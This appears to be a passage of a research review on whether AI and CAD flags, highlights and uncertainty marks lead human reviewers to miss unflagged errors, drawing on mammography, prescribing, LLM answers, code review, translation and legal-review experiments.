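CAD has also been disappointing more generally in clinical use. The best-known study is by Lehman and colleagues (2015). *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports that it covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities and more than 300,000 women, and found no benefit from CAD. Radiologists in the study reportedly detected a smaller share of cancers with CAD than without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Watanabe and colleagues were funded by a company that makes a newer product, so they had a reason to stress the older software's failings, but Kunar and other researchers also describe the study as finding little or no benefit.

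For a radiologist who finds 85% of cancers without CAD, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean finding about 75% with it. The confidence interval runs from 62% to just under 85%, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 23 percentage points.

Missing marks alone could hardly explain a fall of ten percentage points if the software marked most cancers. If it left 10% unmarked, a radiologist who would otherwise have detected 85% of those would lose only 8.5 points by missing them all. If it left 30% unmarked, as in the British trial, detection of the unmarked cancers would have to drop from 85% to about 52% to produce a ten-point fall. That drop is possible, but it is larger than most of the reader experiments found. Differences between the readings with CAD and those without it, or some other factor, may also have contributed.

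The effect could easily go unnoticed in data like those from one high-volume practice. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* reports that the practice found 341 cancers, nine of them only because of the software's marks. Radiologists found 34 of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. The detection rate was 3.2 per 1,000 mammograms both before and after the practice introduced the software.

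Radiologists found those 34 cancers without a mark, but we don't know how many they would have found without the software. If the missing marks had made them overlook another nine, the software's gain would have vanished. They would then have missed nine of 43 unmarked cancers, or about a fifth, which is within the range of the losses in the experiments. The count leaves out any cancer that everybody overlooked. Chance alone could also move a total of 341 cancers by about 18 in either direction, so the practice could not have measured a gain or loss of nine.

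Screening registries have the same difficulty on a larger scale. They can show whether a clinic used CAD and which women were later found to have cancer. To attribute a particular miss to a missing mark, a researcher would also need to know where the marks were, whether the cancer was visible and what the same radiologist would have decided without the software. Kunar and colleagues note that a screening centre learns of a miss only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, which can be three years later.

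Unmarked cancers are also rare for any one reader. The British readers in Gilbert and colleagues' study each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. At about seven cancers per 1,000 women, such a reader would see about 35 cancers a year. If the software failed to mark one in ten, only three or four a year would be unmarked, and the reader would learn very little from experience about what the software misses.

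CADET II, a British trial, had more favourable results. Researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or in both ways. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that one reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, while two readers found 7.06. The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. According to Watanabe and colleagues, a second reader usually increases the number of cancers detected by 5% to 15%, so CAD probably made up for most of that difference. However, the trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, and it reports only total detection.

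The experiments and the practice data can both be right, because far more of the cancers in the experiments were unmarked. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, two-thirds of the cancers lacked a correct mark, and readers with software found 18 percentage points fewer of those. If only a tenth of cancers were unmarked, the same loss would lower total detection by less than two points. If the marks also raised detection of the marked cancers by about two points, total detection would stay about the same, as several of these studies found.

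The effect may also be larger or smaller in practice than in the experiments. Half of the women in the study by Alberdi and colleagues had cancer, and readers behave differently when cancers are common. Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy at work.

### Newer AI for mammograms

Modern systems use deep learning, in which a program learns to recognise cancers from many examples, and they make fewer false marks than the software of the early 2000s. Watanabe and colleagues tested one such system on 90 cancers that radiologists had missed in practice, even with older CAD. Seven radiologists decided whether to recall each woman before and after seeing the AI's marks. On average, they found 51% of the cancers before and 62% after, while false alarms hardly changed.

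Every radiologist improved, but the two with the least experience and one who had trained four decades earlier changed their decisions most. The average radiologist still missed about 34 of the 90 cancers. By the researchers' counts, the AI had flagged about half of those and the radiologists had looked at the flags and dismissed them, so missing marks do not explain those misses. The experiment had no separate reading in which the radiologists expected no AI help, so it could not detect whether expecting help made their first search less careful.

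*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, reports an eye-tracking experiment with a more recent system. Radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI, but there was no evidence that their reading time or the share of cancers they caught had changed.

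Gommers and colleagues interpret the change in where radiologists looked as a more efficient search, which is reasonable if the AI rarely misses a cancer. But the same change could make radiologists less likely to find the few cancers the AI does miss, and an average over all 75 cancers would barely show it. If the AI missed five cancers and radiologists' detection of those five fell by 40 percentage points, total detection would fall by less than three points. Better detection of the other 70 could easily offset that.

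There is still little direct evidence on this. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 article on chest X-rays, notes that many studies have measured accuracy and reading time with AI, but few have measured how the display changes the search. It adds that marks visible from the start may change how radiologists look for abnormalities, whereas marks that appear later let them search in their usual way first.

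AI can also raise detection without guiding the reader's search. Patterson and Kunar describe research by Ng and colleagues in which the AI acted as an independent second reader. If its result differed from the human reader's, another human reviewed the case. This did as well as two human readers, and sometimes better. As long as the first reader decides without seeing the AI's output, a missing flag cannot affect that decision. A good result for AI in screening can therefore show that people cope well with missing marks only if they saw the AI's marks while reading.

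### Alerts that do not appear

Prescribing software works more like a flagger for text, because it checks each prescription and shows an alert only when it finds a problem. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues described at the start, medical students caught 51% of the dangerous prescriptions when they worked without alerts and 22% when the software flagged a safe drug instead.

This table compares that result with those of the mammogram experiments. The last column covers the problems that people found without the software, and shows what share of them they missed with it.

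| Experiment | Problems the software left unmarked | Found without software | Found with software | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Visible cancers, marks elsewhere | 67% | 55% | 18% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Visible cancers, no marks | 54% | 33% | 39% |
| Lyell and colleagues | Dangerous drugs, alert on a safe drug | 51% | 22% | 56% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Interval cancers | 25% | 10% | 60% |

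"Interval cancers" are cancers diagnosed between two rounds of screening. The losses vary too much to give a typical figure, and the study designs also differ. Lyell and colleagues' students always faced a false alert as well, and the mammograms with marks elsewhere always had a false mark. An alert on the wrong drug could do more harm than no alert, because it gives a student something to deal with and may make the case feel finished. In the mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, however, readers lost more on unmarked images than on those with marks in the wrong place.

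One possible reason is that the signals differed in how much they revealed. The older CAD put false marks on most healthy women's mammograms, so an unmarked image was unusual. An alert that interrupts a prescriber looks more like a complete account of what is wrong with the prescription. If so, the effect of flags on an AI draft will depend on how many there are. A reviewer who sees many false flags may keep reading critically and relax only when a page has none. A single precise flag may be more likely to persuade the reviewer that it marks the only problem.

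## What happens when uncertain words in an AI answer are highlighted?

Highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI answer helps people catch an error when the highlight falls on it. In one experiment, highlights doubled the share of people who made the right decision. In another, they made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Hardly any of these experiments measured whether readers missed more of the errors that had no highlight. The one that comes closest added expressions of doubt to some answers but not others, and it found no clear increase in missed errors in the answers without them.

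The participants were ordinary readers, mostly paid online workers, students and office staff.

### Red and green figures in a shopping task

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people in the United States to choose the better delivery vehicle from pairs of SUVs, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. One group saw plain text. Another saw a red background behind every measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. The third group saw the same red backgrounds, plus green ones behind all the other measurements.

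Everyone made three choices. For the first two, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements, and all three groups did well. For the third, they withheld the measurements from each person's first query, so the model often gave a wrong figure. On that choice, 26% of people were right with plain text, 53% with red marks only and 58% with red and green marks. People did significantly better with either display than with plain text. The two displays differed by only about two people, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the green marks helped.

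The marks worked mainly by making people ask again. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with marks made a meaningful follow-up query on the third choice, compared with 2 of 19 without. Asking again worked unusually well in this study because the model had the correct measurements from the second query onwards. In real work, a reviewer who looks up a flagged claim may find nothing, or a source that repeats the mistake.

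Even with marks, many people did not check. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar choice right, compared with 47% of those using an AI tool without marks. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that marks restored only part of the accuracy people lost by relying on the AI.

We can learn little from the result about unflagged errors, because the researchers designed the hard choice so that the model would usually be both wrong and unsure. So the wrong figure was usually red. If the model had been confident in it, one display would have left it plain and the other would have coloured it green. Nobody knows how many people would then have caught the error.

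In the second choice, where most figures were correct and had no red mark, the absence of red did not obviously make people check less. Among people who began with a full comparison, 5 of 24 in the highlighted groups asked a follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 in the plain group, though these numbers are tiny and combine both displays. People in the highlighted groups also did not rate the tool as more reliable. Their average ratings were 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in the plain group.

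### Shaded words in medical answers

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, mentioned at the start, was less encouraging. Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% but did not improve accuracy. There were four groups of 48 people, and all read the same text. One group saw it plain, and another saw improbable words shaded red. A third saw a diagram of the AI's arguments for and against its answer, with an uncertainty percentage on each. The last saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

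When uncertain words were shaded, agreement with the AI rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when it was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out.

With a more accurate AI, the benefit of shading would outweigh the harm. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, shading would raise their accuracy from about 79% to 84%, although they would also accept more of the wrong answers. The size of that harm is uncertain, and a separate analysis in the paper puts the rise in agreement with wrong answers at 11 points. Even with a rise that large, shading would still improve overall accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time.

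Agreement increased, as one would expect if highlights created excess trust. A reader who sees a few red words and decides they don't matter may assume the rest of the answer is sound. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level marks give "local reassurance". One participant reported wanting to double-check when many words were red, which suggests that readers might check less when few words are red.

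But the experiment doesn't prove this, because it didn't record which phrases people relied on or whether the phrase that made an answer wrong was red or plain. Some people may have accepted a wrong answer even though the mistake was red. Others may have looked up the red words, found them correct and reasonably become more confident. The shading may also have made the AI look more careful, which would raise trust in flagged and unflagged words alike. The groups reported nearly the same confidence in the AI's answers, 3.58 out of 5 without shading and 3.62 with it.

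The diagram of the AI's reasoning, by contrast, left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the plain group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram itself as a check.

Most of the searches people skipped may have been unnecessary, so the drop in searching may not be a sign of false security. With the diagram, people ran searches on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The 34% matches the plain group's overall rate, and that group did not search significantly more when the AI was wrong. The diagram therefore seems to have reduced searching mainly where the AI was right. It also presented arguments against the AI's answer, which ordinary flags do not.

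More checking might not have helped these participants much. One reported verifying the answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

Highlighting uncertain words does not always increase agreement with the AI. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered once on their own and again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The study compared plain advice with three ways of discouraging blind trust: highlighting uncertain words, adding a disclaimer, and giving hints instead of a direct answer.

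All three tended to reduce reliance on the advice, even when it was good. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. Participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the highlights, which may explain the difference from the medical experiment. The tasks also required reasoning or estimation, so a highlighted word gave people nothing specific to look up.

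### Marks that show where a fact came from

Marks that signal support instead of doubt can also make people miss errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the facts in their answers that came from the question, with matching marks in the question. They asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong, and students had at most two minutes for each. One group saw the marks, and the other saw the same text without them.

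When uncertain words were highlighted, students recognised 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% without highlighting. But they recognised only 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% without it. Highlighting also cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds.

The marks showed where a number came from, not whether the model had used it correctly. The numbers in a solution can all be copied correctly from the question and still be added up wrongly. Students may have taken the marks as a sign that the whole solution was sound, or stopped checking sooner because the solution looked easy to follow.

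Nguyen and colleagues point out that because models are usually right, the marks should still improve people's judgements overall. By their figures, that holds if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. In a set of 100 answers with ten wrong ones, students with marks would wrongly reject about 14 good answers, compared with 19 without them, but would accept between four and five bad ones instead of about three. For a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes, the additional missed errors could outweigh the benefit of rejecting fewer good answers.

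This result is more relevant to two-sided marking, where a green mark may mean only that the software found a matching source. The "Cancer Absent" messages in the mammogram experiments carried a similar risk. The result does not show what happens when only the doubtful parts are marked.

### Colouring every phrase, or hiding the doubtful ones

A designer can avoid leaving any text unmarked by colouring every phrase according to the software's estimate of its reliability. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared this with colouring only the phrases below a reliability threshold, and with adding numerical scores. Its two experiments each involved 104 IBM employees. In the first, roughly half of the information in the answer was wrong.

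People preferred the version that coloured every phrase. They also trusted the AI more when they saw colours, although the colours revealed many mistakes. In the first experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.6 for plain text, 3.3 with every phrase coloured and 3.2 with only the doubtful phrases coloured.

Do and colleagues suggest that the colours helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. The 87 people who had rated the plain answer as inaccurate trusted the system more after seeing the colours, perhaps because its scores matched their own judgement. The 17 who had rated the answer as accurate trusted it less. But some of this would probably have happened without the colours, because people who give unusually low or high ratings tend to move towards the middle when asked again. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so the order may have affected the results.

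Neither experiment measured whether people found errors. The ratings covered the AI system as a whole, so they cannot show what readers thought about the phrases without a warning colour. Colouring everything removes the ambiguity of uncoloured text, but a false statement that the software rates highly would be green.

Another option is to hide the doubtful content. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees short AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. After reading each biography, the employees judged whether one statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

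| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful facts removed | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful facts replaced with vaguer wording | 90% | 56% |

People did significantly better with either form of hiding than with orange highlights. The difference between orange highlights and plain text was not statistically significant. Still, 66% is surprisingly low for the orange-highlight group. The highlights marked every fact that human fact-checkers had judged wrong, so anyone who simply believed them should have done much better. Fewer people in that group opened Wikipedia, though that difference could be due to chance. Some may have neither checked Wikipedia nor fully trusted the highlights.

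The comparison probably makes hiding flagged facts look more effective than it is. When the researchers asked about a false statement they had removed from the biography, its absence was a clue that it was false. Every error was also flagged, so hiding the flagged facts removed all the mistakes.

A real flagger would miss some errors. With 60% recall, it would leave four in ten in the text, and if the software replaced the others with vaguer wording, readers would see no sign that it had found anything wrong. Both forms of hiding raised ratings of the AI's trustworthiness from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5. That rise was reasonable when the errors were gone, but the same rise could be excess trust if many remained. Do and Geyer recognise that real factuality estimates can be wrong, and call for tests with imperfect ones.

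### Plain answers among doubtful ones

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether flags on some AI answers increase trust in others. In the study, 404 people answered eight medical questions, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person wording (e.g. "I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other saw impersonal wording (e.g. "It's not clear, but it seems"). A control group saw the same answers without these expressions, and a fourth group had no AI.

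The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so a plain answer was just as likely to be wrong as one that expressed doubt. By the earlier formula, a missing flag therefore carried no information, and any extra trust in the plain answers would have been excessive. The table compares how the three groups that had the AI responded to plain answers.

| Response to plain answers | No doubt on any answer | First-person doubt on other answers | Impersonal doubt on other answers |
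|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Used their own internet search | 19.1% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 43.6% | 32.8% |

Expressing doubt about some answers did not clearly make people more confident in the unflagged ones, less likely to search or more likely to miss errors, as would be expected if it had created excess trust. People who saw impersonal wording caught almost exactly the same share of unflagged wrong answers as the control group, and those who saw first-person wording caught more. Agreement was somewhat higher with impersonal wording, but the extra agreement came from questions that the AI had answered correctly.

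Doubt expressed in the first person may have made people more careful with the other answers too. This would be a useful form of the spreading suspicion seen in some of the news experiments. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports a similar benefit from a general warning that marked no particular passage. The warning raised detection of minor inventions in AI-written content from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%, without changing how people judged genuine content.

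The evidence from Kim and colleagues is limited. The analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the figures for the different groups come from separate statistical models. Each participant saw only about two wrong answers without an expression of doubt, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of several percentage points.

The participants also answered one question at a time, so they could not skip the plain answers to get to the doubtful ones. The experiment therefore tested whether people infer that a plain answer is safe, but not whether a red phrase draws attention away from the sentence beside it, another mechanism described earlier.

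### Which experiments could have found the harm?

A fair test needs some unflagged errors, a measure of how many people catch them, and a control group that reads the same text without flags. The table shows how far these experiments meet those conditions.

| Experiment | What had marks | Were there unflagged errors? | Was their detection measured? | Was there a no-flag control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
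| Spatharioti and colleagues | Measurements | Few on the hard choice, by design | No | Yes |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Words, arguments or whole answers | Probably | No, only agreement with whole answers | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues | Words | Probably | No, only reliance on whole answers | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Facts taken from the question | Does not apply, since no mark signalled doubt | No, only judgements of whole answers | Yes |
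| Do and colleagues | Words or phrases | Not by design | No | Yes, always shown first |
| Do and Geyer | Individual facts | No | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Whole answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the experiment by Kim and colleagues meets all three criteria, but it flagged whole answers instead of phrases within a text. Of the two experiments from 2026, the one by Villavicencio and colleagues did not measure detection of unflagged errors separately, and the other had no control group with plain text.

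In the other experiment, reported in *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups doubtful passages, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do about it. They compared it with simpler confidence marks, using 18 participants who had limited time for checking. The system helped people use that time better and reduced their workload. But every participant saw some kind of uncertainty mark, so the experiment could not show whether either display made people neglect the unmarked text.

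In preparation, Mei and colleagues had asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed doubtful in AI-written texts. These readers noticed some problems that shading individual words can easily miss. One person saw that a text said something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. The contradiction appears only when the two sentences are compared, so a flagger that scores one word at a time may mark neither date. A useful study would test whether readers still notice such contradictions when other words on the page are red.

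Real flags can also cover only part of an error, and none of these experiments tested that case separately. When the detector that Huang and Lane tested marked too little of an unsupported passage, its mark was 31 words too short on average. A reader might correct the marked words and leave the rest of the error.

Two experiments with images meet all three conditions, but their results conflict. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. When the AI had missed a defect, people were right 24.6% of the time with its help and 34.8% without it. People given both the AI's help and detailed background information were right 35.7% of the time, so the information seems to have made up for the loss.

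*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) found no such loss. It compared images without marks, images with ordinary highlights and images with softer shading that varied with the software's confidence. When the software had given a target low confidence, people did about as well with ordinary highlights as without marks, and better with the softer shading. The researchers had expected ordinary highlights to make it harder to find targets that the software missed.

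## Do professionals checking AI drafts, translations and code overlook unflagged errors?

Professionals overlook many unflagged errors, but it is unclear whether flags make them overlook more. Code reviewers tended to comment on places that software had pointed out. In the few available comparisons, people missed about as many of the same unflagged errors whether or not other parts of the work were flagged. But these comparisons involved only a handful of errors and people, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Overall, professionals with AI help usually found at least as many serious errors as those without it.

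### Programmers correcting AI-written code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three small Python tasks, each with a faulty solution written by a 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex. They had ten minutes to correct each solution and could run a set of tests on it. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change.

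To find the likely changes, the researchers asked nine other programmers to repair the same solutions. They highlighted the code that at least four out of six had changed. A tool flagging new code would rarely be this accurate.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10 minutes at most) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
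| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights marked code they were likely to change than when highlights marked improbable tokens. The time saved compared with no highlights was only borderline significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlights on improbable tokens often fell on correct code, such as the word "return", and one programmer ignored them as noise.

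The highlights made no visible difference to how much programmers changed the rest of the code. Programmers who saw highlights on likely changes left 87% of the other tokens unchanged. Those without highlights left 79% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that the other display highlighted. Excluding those tokens raises it to about 87% as well (calculated from the reported averages).

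One task, converting numbers to base 7, contained an unflagged error like the paralegal's deadline. Codex's solution added a stray zero to every answer and lacked the code for one special case. The highlight marked the zero but could not mark missing code. Deleting the zero was enough to pass every test, and three of the nine programmers with this display submitted code that still failed in the special case.

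The highlight may not have caused this mistake. Three of ten programmers with highlights on improbable tokens also made it, as did two of eleven with no highlights. The tests may have reassured people more than the highlights did, because the code passed them. Those who made the mistake with highlights on likely changes submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the faster submissions may be a sign of overreliance, but the averages are based on only three people and two people, respectively.

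The results on the hardest task are another hint that highlights can make people stop too soon. Among programmers who finished it within ten minutes, those without highlights passed all the tests. Those with highlights passed an average of 50% when likely changes were highlighted and 33% when improbable tokens were. But at most 11 people per group did this task, and those who finished in time without highlights were probably the strongest programmers.

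In interviews, several programmers said they had taken the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One, discussing how many tokens to highlight, said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Some professionals therefore make this inference, but the experiment does not show that it made them miss more errors.

### Code reviewers with AI comments

A written comment on a line of code directs a reviewer's attention much as a highlight does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested such comments with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed short programs with planted faults, ranging from duplicated code to wrong calculations. They had either no comments, comments from GPT-4, or a complete set covering every planted fault. The researchers wrote the complete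 set themselves but told the developers that it came from an AI.

| | No comments | GPT-4 comments | Complete comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Reviewers given GPT-4's comments reported more issues but did not report more of the planted faults, which two outside developers rated as the most serious. Different reviewers also tended to comment on the same places, which GPT-4 had already pointed out. None of the differences in time were statistically significant.

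These results suggest that reviewers who saw GPT-4's comments missed more of the faults the comments did not cover than reviewers without comments did. Reviewers without comments found half of all the planted faults. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of them on average, so if reviewers kept all the correct comments, they had to find only about one in seven of the remaining faults to reach 50%.

But the faults that GPT-4 missed may also have been the hardest for people to find. Tufano and colleagues did not report how often reviewers without comments found those faults, though they published their data, so someone could check. The estimate of one in seven is also rough because it combines an average with a median. The overall result is uncertain too, since the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, runs from half the odds of finding a fault to twice the odds.

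Comments on some faults can also help reviewers find others. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code, some of whom saw earlier reviewers' comments. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have missed. This fits the finding from visual search that spotting some targets keeps people alert to others of the same kind. Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they looked at first. If flags lead reviewers to start with the flagged files, they may miss more bugs in the other files simply because they read those later.

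More recent work has mostly measured whether developers find AI comments useful. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI's review instead of asking the AI questions as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Neither result shows how many faults people missed.

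GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and a newer one would probably comment on more than 42% of the faults.

### Translators editing machine translations

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how professionals treat unflagged text. In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Each language had four groups of three translators. One group saw no highlights, one saw highlights on words that earlier translators had changed, one saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, and one saw highlights from software trained to detect errors.

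The researchers also checked how the translators without highlights treated the same words. The table shows how much of the text each group changed. The figures for text outside the highlights are calculated from ratios the researchers report.

| Language and source of highlights | Inside, not shown | Inside, shown | Outside, not shown | Outside, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, earlier translators | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
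| Italian, model's uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Italian, trained software | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Dutch, earlier translators | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, model's uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Dutch, trained software | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |

Italian translators with highlights changed more text than the control group, both inside and outside the highlights. Dutch translators with highlights changed about as much as the control group inside the highlighted passages but less outside them, as one would expect if highlights led people to neglect the rest. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may have played a part.

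One unusual translator could also explain the Dutch result. Of the three Dutch translators who worked without highlights, one changed 17% of the medical text and 29% of the social media text outside the places where highlights would have been. The other two averaged 4% and 9%. Translators who saw highlights changed 5% to 7% of the medical text and 7% to 11% of the social media text, so without that one person there would be no sign that highlights led translators to neglect the rest of the text.

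Because translators can change text without correcting errors, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in each language, such as wrong numbers and abbreviations. Translators fixed 44% of them without highlights and 60% to 63% with them.

The trained software did not flag three of these errors in either language, which allows a direct test. The six translators using that software fixed them 36% of the time, compared with 39% for the six without highlights. For the six errors flagged in both languages, the rates were 78% with highlights and 61% without (both comparisons are calculated from the researchers' results for each error). The highlights therefore helped translators fix flagged errors without clearly making them miss more of the unflagged ones.

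A few more errors could easily change this result. One of the three unflagged errors was a wrong abbreviation in a passage that contained another wrong abbreviation, which the software flagged in Italian. That highlight may have helped translators notice both. Translators corrected the other two errors 42% of the time with highlights and 58% without, a difference of two corrections out of 12.

Professionals also missed serious errors that were highlighted. In one medical abstract, the researchers had removed a negation, so a sentence that originally reported no significant differences now reported significant ones. The uncertainty display highlighted this error in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw the highlight fixed it, compared with three of the six who worked without highlights.

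None of the displays made translators consistently faster, and the effect on overall quality varied between languages. After editing, the Italian translations contained an average of 19 major errors without highlights, 6 with highlights from earlier translators, and 42 with highlights based on the model's uncertainty. The Dutch averages were 24, 32 and 18. With three translators per group, these differences may be due more to the translators than to the highlights.

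Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the software had missed errors. This matches the laboratory finding that people stop trusting an alarm's silence once they know it often misses problems. Translators can notice a miss more easily than someone reviewing a draft without a source, because they have the original text next to the translation.

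### Law students reviewing court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment against a person who does not respond to a lawsuit, but it must first check that the company claiming the debt has met several legal requirements. The assistant reads the files, about 55 pages per case on average, marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and quotes the evidence. This is two-sided marking, so a defect marked "Satisfied" corresponds to an unflagged error that is also explicitly marked as correct.

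After training, 66 law students each received 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and were about 26% faster. They did not miss more defects overall, as this table shows.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 91% | 97% |
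| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Altogether, students found about 75 of the 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it. The fall for addresses was a single defect. However, these totals combine defects that the assistant caught with those that it wrongly marked "Satisfied", so a large gain on the defects it caught could hide a loss on those it missed.

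Worledge and colleagues looked separately at the assistant's mistakes. Students who used the assistant corrected most of them, but on the requirements it got wrong, they tended to do slightly worse than students who worked without it. This suggests some overreliance, but the comparison counts missed defects and false alarms together.

The time limit may also have made the assistant look better. When the ten minutes ran out, the website automatically marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower students would have missed defects they never had time to look for. Students without the assistant were slower, and some of its benefit may therefore have come from saving time instead of pointing out defects. Saving time would be useful in a busy court, but it is weak evidence about whether people trusted a wrong "Satisfied".

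The assistant could be even more useful in the court, where staff have only about four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 requests that the court had granted, the researchers found six that it should have refused because of serious defects. The law students found three-quarters of the defects without help, so a wrong "Satisfied" could make them miss more defects they would otherwise have caught than it would for court staff.

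Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which AI highlighting helped 206 law students work through legal complaints 30% faster with no measured loss of quality.

### Experts checking an AI's scores

Experts do not simply accept an AI's judgement when they have already formed their own. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and explanations. They had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors.

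An inflated score is like a missing flag because it suggests that there is no problem. The experts rejected nine inflated scores 51% of the time and 17 scores that were too low 40% of the time. They were somewhat better at catching the AI's misses than its false alarms, but the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The difference may also reflect the size of the planted errors, since experts caught 55% of the four-point errors and only 29% of the two-point ones.

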